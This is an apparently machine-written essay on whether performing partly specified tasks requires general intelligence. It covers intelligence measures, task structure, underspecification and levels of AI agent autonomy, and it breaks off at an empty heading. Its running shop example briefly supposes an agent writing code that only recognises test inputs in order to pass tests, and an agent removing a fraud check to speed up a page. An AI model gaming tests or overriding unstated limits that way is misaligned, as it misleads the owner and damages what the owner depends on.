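# Autonomy and general intelligence: does handling partly specified tasks require general intelligence?

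## The claim and what it means by general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do well, or learn to do well, at about as wide a range of tasks as a person can, including tasks its builders never had in mind. Researchers disagree about how to recognise one. A common rule of thumb is to judge a system by how much people have to tell it. A chess program needs complete rules and a definition of winning, whereas a competent employee can work out the details of a vague request. On this view, an AI system that works well from loose instructions shows general intelligence, because filling in the missing details takes broad knowledge and the ability to learn.

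Suppose the owner of a small online shop gives a worker three instructions. The first is "make this function pass these tests". The function is a piece of code that calculates postage, and the tests are short programs that check its answers, so the worker knows exactly when the job is finished. The second is "make our checkout page faster". The worker has to decide who it should be faster for and by how much. The page may be slow because of large images or a fraud check, so the worker also has to decide which of these to change and what the owner would be upset to lose. The third is "run the shop". For this, the worker must decide what to sell, what to charge, and what it would mean to run the shop well.

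A partly specified task is one whose instructions leave the performer to settle the method, the goal, the standard of success, the context or the limits. Each thing left open is a gap. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing AI agents, gives an example much like the checkout request, "optimize the code", which a capable coding agent should recognise as incomplete. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses "underspecification" more narrowly, to mean the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Even the postage job has a small gap, because the worker could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. That code would pass the tests but be useless to the shop.

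Task autonomy is the ability to complete a given task without human help. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) uses "autonomy" in a different sense, grading it both by how much human intervention a system needs and by how diverse the situations are in which it works correctly. The second scale already contains much of what people mean by generality, so anyone who uses it will find autonomy and generality rising together, regardless of how machines actually perform.

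### Three claims that people run together

The necessity claim holds that any system that can perform partly specified tasks across many domains must have general intelligence. Part of its appeal comes from what AI can do without general intelligence. Foresight Institute's *Learning and search* assumes that AI can handle any particular well-specified task if human programmers put enough effort into it. "Well-specified" means, roughly, that the programmers can list in advance the kinds of thing the task involves and write code to recognise them and predict their behaviour. The postage function is well-specified in this sense, but running the shop is not. When programmers cannot do this work in advance, it is natural to suppose that the system needs general intelligence to do it during the task.

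The proxy claim, which is weaker, is that how autonomously a system can work is good evidence of how generally capable it is. Someone who believes this can accept exceptions, much as a doctor can treat fever as evidence of infection without thinking that every fever has that cause.

The converse claim is that a system with general intelligence can work autonomously or can easily learn to. *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents* (2020) states a strong version in its title, and does not count an agent as autonomous if it lacks an agenda or acts against the one it has. An older forum post, *autonomy: the missing AGI ingredient?*, gives a reason to doubt the converse claim. It argues that generative models were much closer to human-level perception and synthesis of text and pictures than systems trained by trial and reward were to human-level autonomy. That comparison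 concerns an earlier generation of models, but breadth and autonomy may need separate training even if it no longer holds.

None of these claims entails another. A hypothetical world could have many warehouse robots that work for months without help but can only move boxes. It could also have many advisers that can master any subject but lose track of a job after ten minutes and cannot easily learn to stay on it. A few other machines could run a shop or a hospital from a one-line request, and all of these have general intelligence. In this world the necessity claim is true. The proxy claim is false because a machine that works without help is most likely a warehouse robot, and the converse claim is false because of the advisers.

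In a second world, nearly all machines lie along a line from narrow and dependent to broad and independent, perhaps because the same budgets pay for both breadth and independence. The proxy claim is true there. If this world also contains a single adviser, the converse claim fails. The necessity claim fails too if the world contains one enormous bundle of hand-written programs that performs partly specified tasks across many domains without general intelligence. Each program fills the gaps in its own trade's tasks with defaults that its programmers chose, and none can learn a trade outside the bundle. The proxy claim still holds because two exceptions hardly change the overall trend.

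The converse claim would be the only true one if every machine with general intelligence readily worked by itself, but bundles and box-movers outnumbered such machines a thousand to one. Working alone would then be poor evidence of breadth, and the bundles would again refute the necessity claim.

The claims therefore need different evidence. One real bundle of this kind would refute the necessity claim, and one real adviser would refute the converse claim. Neither would weaken the proxy claim much, because it depends on measurements across many systems.

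### Legg and Hutter's measure

General intelligence, in all three claims, is the ability to do well, or to learn to do well, at a wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody foresaw when building the system. The best-known attempt to make this idea exact comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists, and drew out what they had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

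$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
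- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that one should expect when agent $\pi$ acts in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the universal intelligence of the agent, is the sum of its expected rewards over all these environments, each with the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is a test question that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. A fourth-degree polynomial fits those numbers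 and continues with 58, but an intelligent person answers 10.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is a fairly complex environment and so carries little weight, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then takes the action that looks best nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. The simple learner would lose every chess game to Deep Blue but still scores higher, because it can exploit basic regularities almost anywhere. They also observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened.

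The measure is more closely connected to partly specified tasks than this comparison suggests. An agent needs a way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit the agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would assume that the agent understands language. Legg and Hutter instead give the agent a reward signal and let it discover what produces the reward, which is how people train animals. For the shop worker, this would be like having an owner who gives no instructions but pays more on some evenings than on others.

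Every environment in the sum is thus a task with gaps, and an agent has to fill them to score well. The necessity claim would be nearly true by definition if it covered every computable environment, because succeeding at partly specified tasks in all of them is general intelligence on this measure. But the claim covers only "many domains", which is far less. The gaps are also different, because a worker who speeds up the checkout page by removing the fraud check gets no immediate signal that this was a mistake, and has to know or guess what the owner would want. Legg and Hutter's formula cannot settle whether that takes general intelligence.

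Nobody can calculate the measure either, because no program computes $K$ for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) accepts that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A smaller set of environments can replace $E$, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out, but the score then depends on who chose the set. The measure also doesn't define a human-level score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and Legg and Hutter leave open whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

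### Capability and generality

A single score also hides how a system earned it. Two systems can be equally able overall and differ greatly in how they spread that ability, so it helps to measure the two things separately. Arrange tasks by difficulty $h$, and let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system gets right. Capability is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh$$

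This is roughly how far up the scale of difficulty the system reaches. Generality depends on where the successes lie. A perfectly general system would solve every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. Departures from that pattern show up in the spread:

$$S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}$$

The spread, $S$, is zero for the perfectly general system, and it grows as failures appear among the easy tasks and successes among the hard ones. Generality is $1/S$. The figures below are invented, and each level covers one unit of difficulty, starting from zero.

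| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| System B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.45 | 0.41 |

Suppose the shop produces five kinds of job in equal numbers. System B can do three of them, say programming, bookkeeping and stock forecasting, at any level of difficulty, but cannot do the other two at all. System A can do the easy version of all five and does worse as the jobs get harder. The two systems have the same capability. If the owner tells each to run the shop, B will leave even the simplest customer complaint unanswered, while A will deal with the complaint but do the difficult stock forecast badly.

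This definition of generality doesn't require high performance. An assistant that does an enormous range of simple things, and nothing hard, is very general. AGI also requires a certain level of performance, usually human level. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make the same distinction in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which requires a system to be both highly capable and highly general. Other schemes divide generality into discrete levels instead of treating it as a continuous quantity. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one with two levels, narrow and general, and another with five.

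Measuring generality up to a level of difficulty also helps answer an objection to the idea of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no system with finite resources could have strong ability across the vast set of tasks that some definitions of AGI demand. That may well be right, but it doesn't rule out a system that does all the easy and moderately hard tasks, or one that quickly learns tasks it couldn't do at first. The paper also notes that definitions based on learning have an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation, whereas definitions based on performance require an endless supply of benchmarks.

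Humans are the usual example of this limited kind of generality. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers no formal definition, but it points out that humans build skyscrapers and moon rockets even though their distant ancestors never did work that could have caused evolution to select for those skills. The abilities humans inherited must therefore be useful for more than the problems they evolved to solve.

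The method's weak point is its scale of difficulty. Weng (2009) observed that computers have long done well at tasks people find very hard, such as chess, and badly at tasks people find easy, such as seeing and hearing. A machine can therefore look general or erratic depending on how the tasks are ranked.

### How autonomy entered the definition of AGI

The link between autonomy and general intelligence is nearly as old as the term AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term's first use to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain, reason with general knowledge and can serve wherever an operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. This definition requires breadth but does not mention self-direction. Legg independently coined the term again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing, and that book linked AGI to autonomy.

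Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, described AGI, "loosely speaking", as systems with some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. They contrasted this with "narrow AI", programs for specific tasks such as playing chess or driving cars. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that controls itself and also has its own thoughts, worries and feelings.

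The definition requires both autonomy and general problem-solving, but it gives no reason to think that either needs the other. If autonomous self-control is part of what "AGI" means, then every AGI is autonomous and the converse claim looks true, but only by definition. This does not support the necessity claim, which infers general intelligence from performance. The three claims are worth testing only if the definition of general intelligence leaves out autonomy.

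Later writers continued to link autonomy with general intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that scores on a fixed task are not enough when we need "autonomy in handling situations that the system creator did not plan for". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats generality as a separate dimension, but also describes more general agents as able to set and pursue their own objectives across domains. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence more clearly, and describes AGI as combining all three.

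Some of these formulations rely on the idea that a general system can handle problems its makers did not foresee. Handling unforeseen problems is different from handling partly specified tasks. A new board game with complete rules is unforeseen, but its rules fully specify what counts as winning. "Make our checkout page faster" leaves much unspecified, but a worker who has done the same job for a hundred other shops may fill every gap from habit. Legg and Hutter say that the ability to handle a hard problem immediately comes from experience, and they reserve "intelligence" for adapting and learning quickly.

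## What a task can leave unspecified

An experienced worker might hear "make our checkout page faster" as a complete instruction, but a new worker would have questions. One way to sort them is by what the owner would have to add to the request. The method is a procedure for doing the job, such as shrinking the pictures and loading the fraud check last. The goal is what the change is for, which could be to stop customers giving up before they pay or to climb the search rankings. The standard of success needs a measurement and a threshold, say two seconds on a three-year-old phone. Context is what the worker doesn't know about the situation, for instance that most orders come from places with slow connections or that the biggest sale of the year starts on Friday. Limits are things the worker must not do along the way, like switching off the fraud check or taking the shop offline on a Saturday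 afternoon.

The shop owner's other two instructions can have gaps of the same kinds, though the postage job has far fewer.

| Gap | "Make this function pass these tests" | "Run the shop" |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How to write the calculation | Nearly every decision of the working day |
| Goal | None, if passing the tests is all the owner wants | Profit, growth or a quiet life for the owner |
| Standard of success | None: each test passes or fails | What would count as a good year |
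| Context | Which countries the shop posts to, if the tests don't show it | Suppliers, rivals, debts, the season |
| Unstated limits | Don't write code that merely recognises the test inputs | The law, the owner's savings, the shop's reputation |

The kinds can overlap. The worker's goal is a faster page, but for the owner that is only a way to get more sales, and letting customers buy without an account might do that more cheaply. A worker who asks about the goal may therefore discover that the instruction was a poor choice of method. Context often fills other gaps, since a worker who knows about the slow connections hardly needs to be told to start with the pictures. Limits are the hardest to specify in advance. The owner can write down one goal and one threshold, but nobody could list everything that would upset the owner, and the worker may get no warning before doing one of those things.

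### Well-defined and ill-structured problems

Early AI researchers considered a problem fully specified as long as it had a standard of success. The 1955 *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, called a problem well-defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) used almost the same definition and gave theorem proving and games with precise rules as examples.

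Minsky also considered a machine with only a comparator, which picks the better of any two attempts. A comparator sets no goal, so it doesn't make a problem well-defined. But if its rankings are consistent, one can still ask the machine to do the best it can in the time available. The checkout request is a problem of this sort. The worker can use a stopwatch to find which of two versions of the page is faster, but not to decide when to stop improving it.

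According to *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973), the psychologist Walter Reitman was the first to discuss incompletely defined problems at length. Reitman studied a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up one theme in turn. At the outset, almost the only requirement was that the piece be a fugue. Reitman called this an open constraint, meaning a requirement that is incompletely specified. Further requirements arose as the composer divided the fugue into an exposition, a development and a conclusion, and divided the exposition into smaller parts.

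Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, collected six conditions that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. The conditions use the idea of a problem space, the set of situations a solver can represent, together with the moves between them.

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting point, the goal, and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
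3. The space can also represent the moves, including those that the solver might consider but the rules forbid.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver may acquire about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the space reflects with complete accuracy how the world will respond.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and search.

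A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets these conditions. The postage job meets them fairly well. The checkout job fails the first condition, because the owner has set no threshold, and the fifth, because nobody can predict exactly how customers will react to a changed page. The list covers limits only as rules about which moves are legal, so it is little help with limits that nobody has stated.

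Few problems meet all six conditions. In chess a best move exists in principle, but no player can compute it in most positions. A program therefore picks moves by a rough estimate of how good the resulting positions are, then learns from the opponent's replies how far off the estimate was. Simon concluded that choosing a single move can be a well-structured problem, while playing a whole game is an ill-structured one. Theorem proving fails the fourth condition whenever the prover uses something from outside the original problem space, such as an analogy with another proof. Simon even wrote, admitting a little exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver.

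The conditions also depend on the solver, because a computation that is practicable for one may be impracticable for another. Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. If the architect uses a standard plan, the job is fairly well structured. If the architect wants an original design, the materials could include marble, camel hide or ice, and the architect starts with no test for whether a design is right. The client may have given the same instructions in both cases.

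Simon described how an architect gets from a vague brief to a plan. Thinking of a house leads the architect to a floor plan and a structure, then from the structure to roofing and utilities, which include a heating system. Designing the heating system is a well-structured problem, with an indoor temperature to maintain, a coldest day to plan for and a known rate at which the walls lose heat. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments helped settle the details, and specialists added requirements as the design reached their subjects.

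In this process the missing requirements come from memory, a handbook or a colleague. Simon pointed out that some may never come to mind, and that the architect may satisfy others early on, then forget them and violate them in the final design. A worker can overlook the fraud check in the same two ways, by never thinking of it or by protecting it at first and forgetting it later.

Simon concluded that machines would need no fundamentally new mechanism for ill-structured problems, only a large store of knowledge and a way to recognise when part of it became relevant. If he was right, a system could get better at partly specified tasks just by knowing more. This casts doubt on the need for general intelligence in any single trade, where people could fill the store by hand. But the necessity claim concerns many domains, and Simon acknowledged that researchers had little experience building or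 using such stores.

### Weng's measure of task muddiness

Simon's conditions don't give a task a score. Weng (2004), in *Muddy Tasks and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*, proposed a scale on which one could compare chess with face recognition or any other task. Weng (2008), in *Task Muddiness, Intelligence Metrics, and the Necessity of Autonomous Mental Development*, gave a fuller account, which appeared in print in 2009. A muddy task is the opposite of a clean one, and 26 factors contribute to its muddiness. They fall into five categories:

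- The external environment has five factors: how well the programmer knows the surroundings, and how complex, controlled, changeable and foreseeable they are.
- The input has eight. They include whether it comes raw from a sensor or tidied up by a person, how large it is, how much irrelevant background it contains, how much of the object is hidden from view, and whether the agent has to go and find it.
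- The internal environment, meaning the agent's brain, has five. These are how much it must store, whether somebody supplies its way of representing the task, whether a trainer can observe its state, whether a trainer can set that state directly, and how complicated a stretch of the past it must keep in mind.
- The output has four, such as its size and whether people can use it without further processing.
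- The goal has four: how hard it is to describe in mathematical terms, whether it changes, whether the builders know it when they make the machine, and whether it reaches the machine in a programming language or in ordinary speech.

Each factor gets a score of at least 1, and the muddiness of the task is the product of the scores:

$$m = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n, \qquad m_i \geq 1$$

A factor that adds no muddiness scores 1 and leaves the product unchanged. Multiplying also means that one muddy feature alone doesn't make a task very muddy. A task with scores of 5 and 1 comes to 5, while one with scores of 3 and 3 comes to 9. Weng rejected plotting the scores on a graph and measuring the distance from the origin because that would make the first task muddier than the second.

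Suppose the shop's owner wants a camera above the packing table to read the barcodes on crumpled parcels, as well as the postage function and the checkout page. The scores in this example are invented. The first five rows contain one factor from each category, and the two rows below the first product are further input factors from Weng's list.

| Factor | Postage function | Barcodes | Faster checkout |
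|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable surroundings | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Raw input | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Complicated past to keep in mind | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Size of output | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Goal hard to describe mathematically | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Product of five factors** | **2** | **8** | **36** |
| Background in the input | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Parts hidden from view | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Product of seven factors** | **2** | **72** | **36** |

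Weng warns that the result depends very much on which factors one includes. The checkout job is more than four times as muddy as the barcodes on five factors, but only half as muddy on seven. The full list has twice as many factors for input as for goals, so tasks that involve difficult seeing and hearing have more chances to score highly. Weng also doesn't require the factors to be independent, so two of them can count much the same difficulty twice. The same caution applies to the "messiness" factors that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later drew up.

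Turning raw quantities into scores is another problem. For a raw quantity $x_i$, Weng suggests the formula

$$m_i = a_i \log_2(x_i + 1) + 1$$

where $a_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the factor's importance. Take the size of the input, which is the number of different inputs the agent might receive. A single letter or digit has 36 possible values, and with $a_i = 0.5$ it scores about 3.6. A picture of 240 by 320 pixels, each with 256 shades, scores about 307,000 at the same setting. The picture would swamp every other factor unless somebody chose a tiny value of $a_i$ to prevent it. Weng advises readers to use the scale intuitively and not to compare tasks by exact numbers, and this calculation suggests why.

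Weng sorts tasks into three broad classes. Clean tasks include word processing, industrial control and computer chess. Muddy tasks include recognising objects, understanding speech and translating text. Very muddy tasks include learning any subject that a person could learn, even one the machine's maker knows nothing about, and discovering new knowledge. On Weng's view, a task's muddiness doesn't change as technology advances, so translation is still a muddy task even though translation software is now commonplace. Weng argues that very muddy tasks require a machine that learns autonomously.

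Weng then uses the scale to measure intelligence. An agent counts as more intelligent if it performs muddier tasks and a wider variety of them. If a programmer worked out the task and wrote that understanding into the machine, Weng credits the programmer with the intelligence. An agent that learned to perform many kinds of muddy task on its own would be highly intelligent by definition. The measure therefore can't provide evidence for the necessity claim, because its definition already includes the link between muddy tasks and intelligence that the claim asserts.

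A muddy task need not have many gaps. In 2004 Weng assessed the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by a US defence research agency, factor by factor. The race counted as a muddy task because the surroundings were changing and unforeseeable, and the input was raw video with complex backgrounds. But all four goal factors were clean: the goal was simple to describe, fixed, known to the builders in advance, and easy to convey to the vehicle. The race left a great deal open about how to drive but very little about what to achieve. The checkout job is nearly the reverse, since its digital input is tidy but what the owner wants is left open.

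Three of the internal factors in the same analysis had no fixed value because they depended on how the builders designed the vehicle. This dependence is hard to reconcile with Weng's claim that a task's muddiness doesn't depend on who performs it. Simon's view that structure depends on the solver fits these factors better.

### Two meanings of underspecification

Muddiness describes a task, whereas *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* uses "underspecification" to describe a system that reaches a goal without being told how. The paper compares this to an employer delegating a job without explaining how to complete it. It lists underspecification as one of four characteristics that make a system more of an agent. The other three are acting on the world without a human in between, behaving as if pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over a long period.

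The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the references and write the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic. Under the paper's definition, the goal is given and only the method is left open. But in this example the user also no longer specifies which papers are relevant, so the system has to decide part of what counts as success.

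The paper cites *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for the term, but D'Amour and colleagues use it differently. They apply it to the whole procedure of training a model and then checking it on data held back from training. The procedure is underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on the held-back data. Those models may behave very differently when people use them on other kinds of data.

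A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ the average number of days they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only this rate. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But in the model, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting guess for $D$ determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

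They found the same effect in larger models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test pictures the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones.

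*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* treats a task as partly specified when somebody gives a system an instruction and the system has to work out what to do. The image classifiers, however, all had the same clearly specified job of labelling pictures. Their training procedure left open which of many possible models would result, and the random seed determined that.

The two senses may still be connected in practice. If training leaves a model's behavior partly to chance, two models with equal test scores could handle the unspecified part of the same request differently. One might preserve the fraud check while the other removes it. D'Amour and colleagues did not test models on requests of this kind, so their results only suggest this possibility.

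### Why a gap is not the same as difficulty

A task can be fully specified and still be practically impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem is simple to state, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Suppose a worker receives the theorem in a formal language, a program that checks proofs, and an instruction to try every string of symbols in order of length until the program accepts one. Those instructions specify the method, the goal and the standard of success. Since a proof exists, the search would eventually find one, but it would take longer than anyone could wait.

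Minsky made the same point about well-defined problems in general. In one sense they are all trivial, because a blind search through every possibility will find any solution that exists. But searching all of chess would involve about $10^{120}$ move choices, and Minsky reckoned that even a computer built from all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long. A missing method is the kind of gap most similar to difficulty, because anyone with a mechanical test for success can already try everything and lacks only a faster method.

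An easy errand, on the other hand, can be full of gaps. "Get a card for Sam, who's leaving on Friday" leaves out which card to buy, how much to spend, where to go and what Sam finds funny. Most people would manage it without asking anything, because almost any card will do. A gap causes trouble when few ways of filling it are acceptable and the worker can't easily tell which. "Make our checkout page faster" has both kinds of gap. The owner probably won't care which program the worker uses to shrink the pictures, but will care a great deal what happens to the fraud check.

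Simon's sixth condition blurs this distinction by counting a problem as less well structured if solving it takes an impracticable amount of computation. That suited his aim of understanding how real solvers cope with limited time and memory. For judging general intelligence, it is better to separate what a task leaves unspecified from how difficult it is. A system that fails to speed up the checkout page may have misjudged what the owner wanted, or it may be bad at web programming. One way to find out is to give it the same job with the method, threshold and limits spelled out. If it still fails, the vagueness of the original request was probably not the main obstacle.

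## Four meanings of autonomy

A coding agent can fail to speed up the checkout page even when it understands the request and has the skill. Perhaps it must get the owner's approval for each edit, and the owner has gone to bed. Whether the agent counts as autonomous depends on what the word means. Besides task autonomy, the ability to finish a job without help, it has three other senses:

- Permitted autonomy is how much a system may do without human approval, whatever it is able to do.
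- Independence from the designer's knowledge is the extent to which a system acts on what it has learned itself instead of what its builders knew.
- Goal autonomy is the capacity to set or revise one's own goals.

The agent waiting for the sleeping owner has very little permitted autonomy, but it may have plenty of task autonomy.

### Finishing a task without help

In robotics, autonomy commonly means the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from this definition. The definition doesn't require the system to achieve anything, so a robot vacuum cleaner that ran all night without cleaning the room would meet it. Task autonomy also requires the system to finish the job, and some researchers measure it by the most complex task a system completes reliably.

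An agent may have task autonomy for one job and lack it for another. It might write the postage function alone but need help with the checkout page. Someone watching an agent work can also underestimate its task autonomy, because the agent may ask the owner a question it could have answered sensibly itself.

### Five roles for the user

The survey *Defining AI Agents* sorts scales of autonomy by whether they grade the tasks an agent performs, the agent's role (as Morris and colleagues do) or the user's role. Feng and colleagues, who grade the user's role, define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They describe five levels, each with a different role for the user, and illustrate them with an agent that helps to produce a research report, using the same model, tools and request at every level.

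1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work, and the agent helps on demand. It might suggest search queries, summarise an article or complete a line of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent plan together and divide the work. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, but asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take control.
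4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it can't continue by itself. It may need a password, or consent for an action with serious consequences.
5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

These roles also determine who fills the gaps in a loose request. If a user asks for a report in one vague sentence, a consultant-level agent may ask what the user wants from it. An approver-level agent picks a format and asks only for confirmation, and an observer-level agent writes the report without asking. The same request can therefore be a partly specified task for an observer-level agent but hardly one for an operator-level agent, whose user settles most of the details.

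Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can have a lot of autonomy on simple, well-scoped tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A developer can limit agency by restricting the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator, but does thousands of sums unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy.

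The argument is more convincing for reducing autonomy than for increasing it. A developer can make any agent wait for approval. But removing the approval step from a weak agent doesn't make it able to finish the checkout page, and may only mean that nobody stops it from breaking the page. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, but they claim that developers can still choose how autonomous an agent is once its capability is fixed.

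Permission and ability are harder to separate when measuring autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, the user gives approvals and rejections in the next round, then advice in the one after, and so on until the agent passes. If the pass mark is 80%, an agent that scores 55% alone, 60% with approvals and 85% with advice belongs at the consultant level.

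Two different agents could both be rated at the approver level on this test. One could finish the work alone, but its developer makes it wait for approval. The other would make a damaging mistake unless someone rejected it. A tester could tell them apart by switching off the approval requirement and running both again. The difference also matters for safety. If an agent fails to earn money by itself only because it lacks a simple approval, Feng and colleagues consider it about as risky as one that succeeds.

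### How much freedom users grant

Users also decide how much an agent may do without their approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

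Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step in advance. None of Feng and colleagues' roles quite describes this. The "human-on-the-loop" level in an OECD scheme, which *Defining AI Agents* reproduces, is closer because the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it.

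The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected jumps at each model release if capability alone were driving it. The company concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice.

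That may be true, but turn lengths are weak evidence for it. Anthropic mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but cautions that this figure is not directly comparable to turn length. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while turn length is the time the model runs. A model that did a five-hour job in 40 minutes would produce a 40-minute turn with no overhang. The smooth rise could also come from people adopting each new model gradually.

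Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. So more freedom did not stop results from improving, but the model and the product may have improved over the same months.

A change in default settings shows the difference between permission and ability more clearly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans began using an automated check in August 2026 instead of asking the user for approval. Users had been approving 97% of requests. The change gave the agent more freedom without requiring any change in what the model could do. The earlier approval figures therefore describe a default that many users no longer have.

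The agent also limits its own freedom. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, Anthropic found that 35% offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% requested credentials or access. The first two groups concern gaps in the task, while the last concerns permission. For such reasons, Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment that depends on the model, the user and the product together. However, a model made these classifications, and the data come from one company's product, which people use mostly for programming.

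Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. So in a typical session, the user settled most of the goal and the standard of success, while the agent settled most of the details of the method.

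The same study found that one prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's prompt. Anthropic identified experts partly by how precisely they framed their directions, so some long stretches of independent work may reflect a well-specified task instead of a generally capable agent. This is a problem for the proxy claim if one measures autonomy by how long an agent works unattended.

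### Independence from the designer's knowledge

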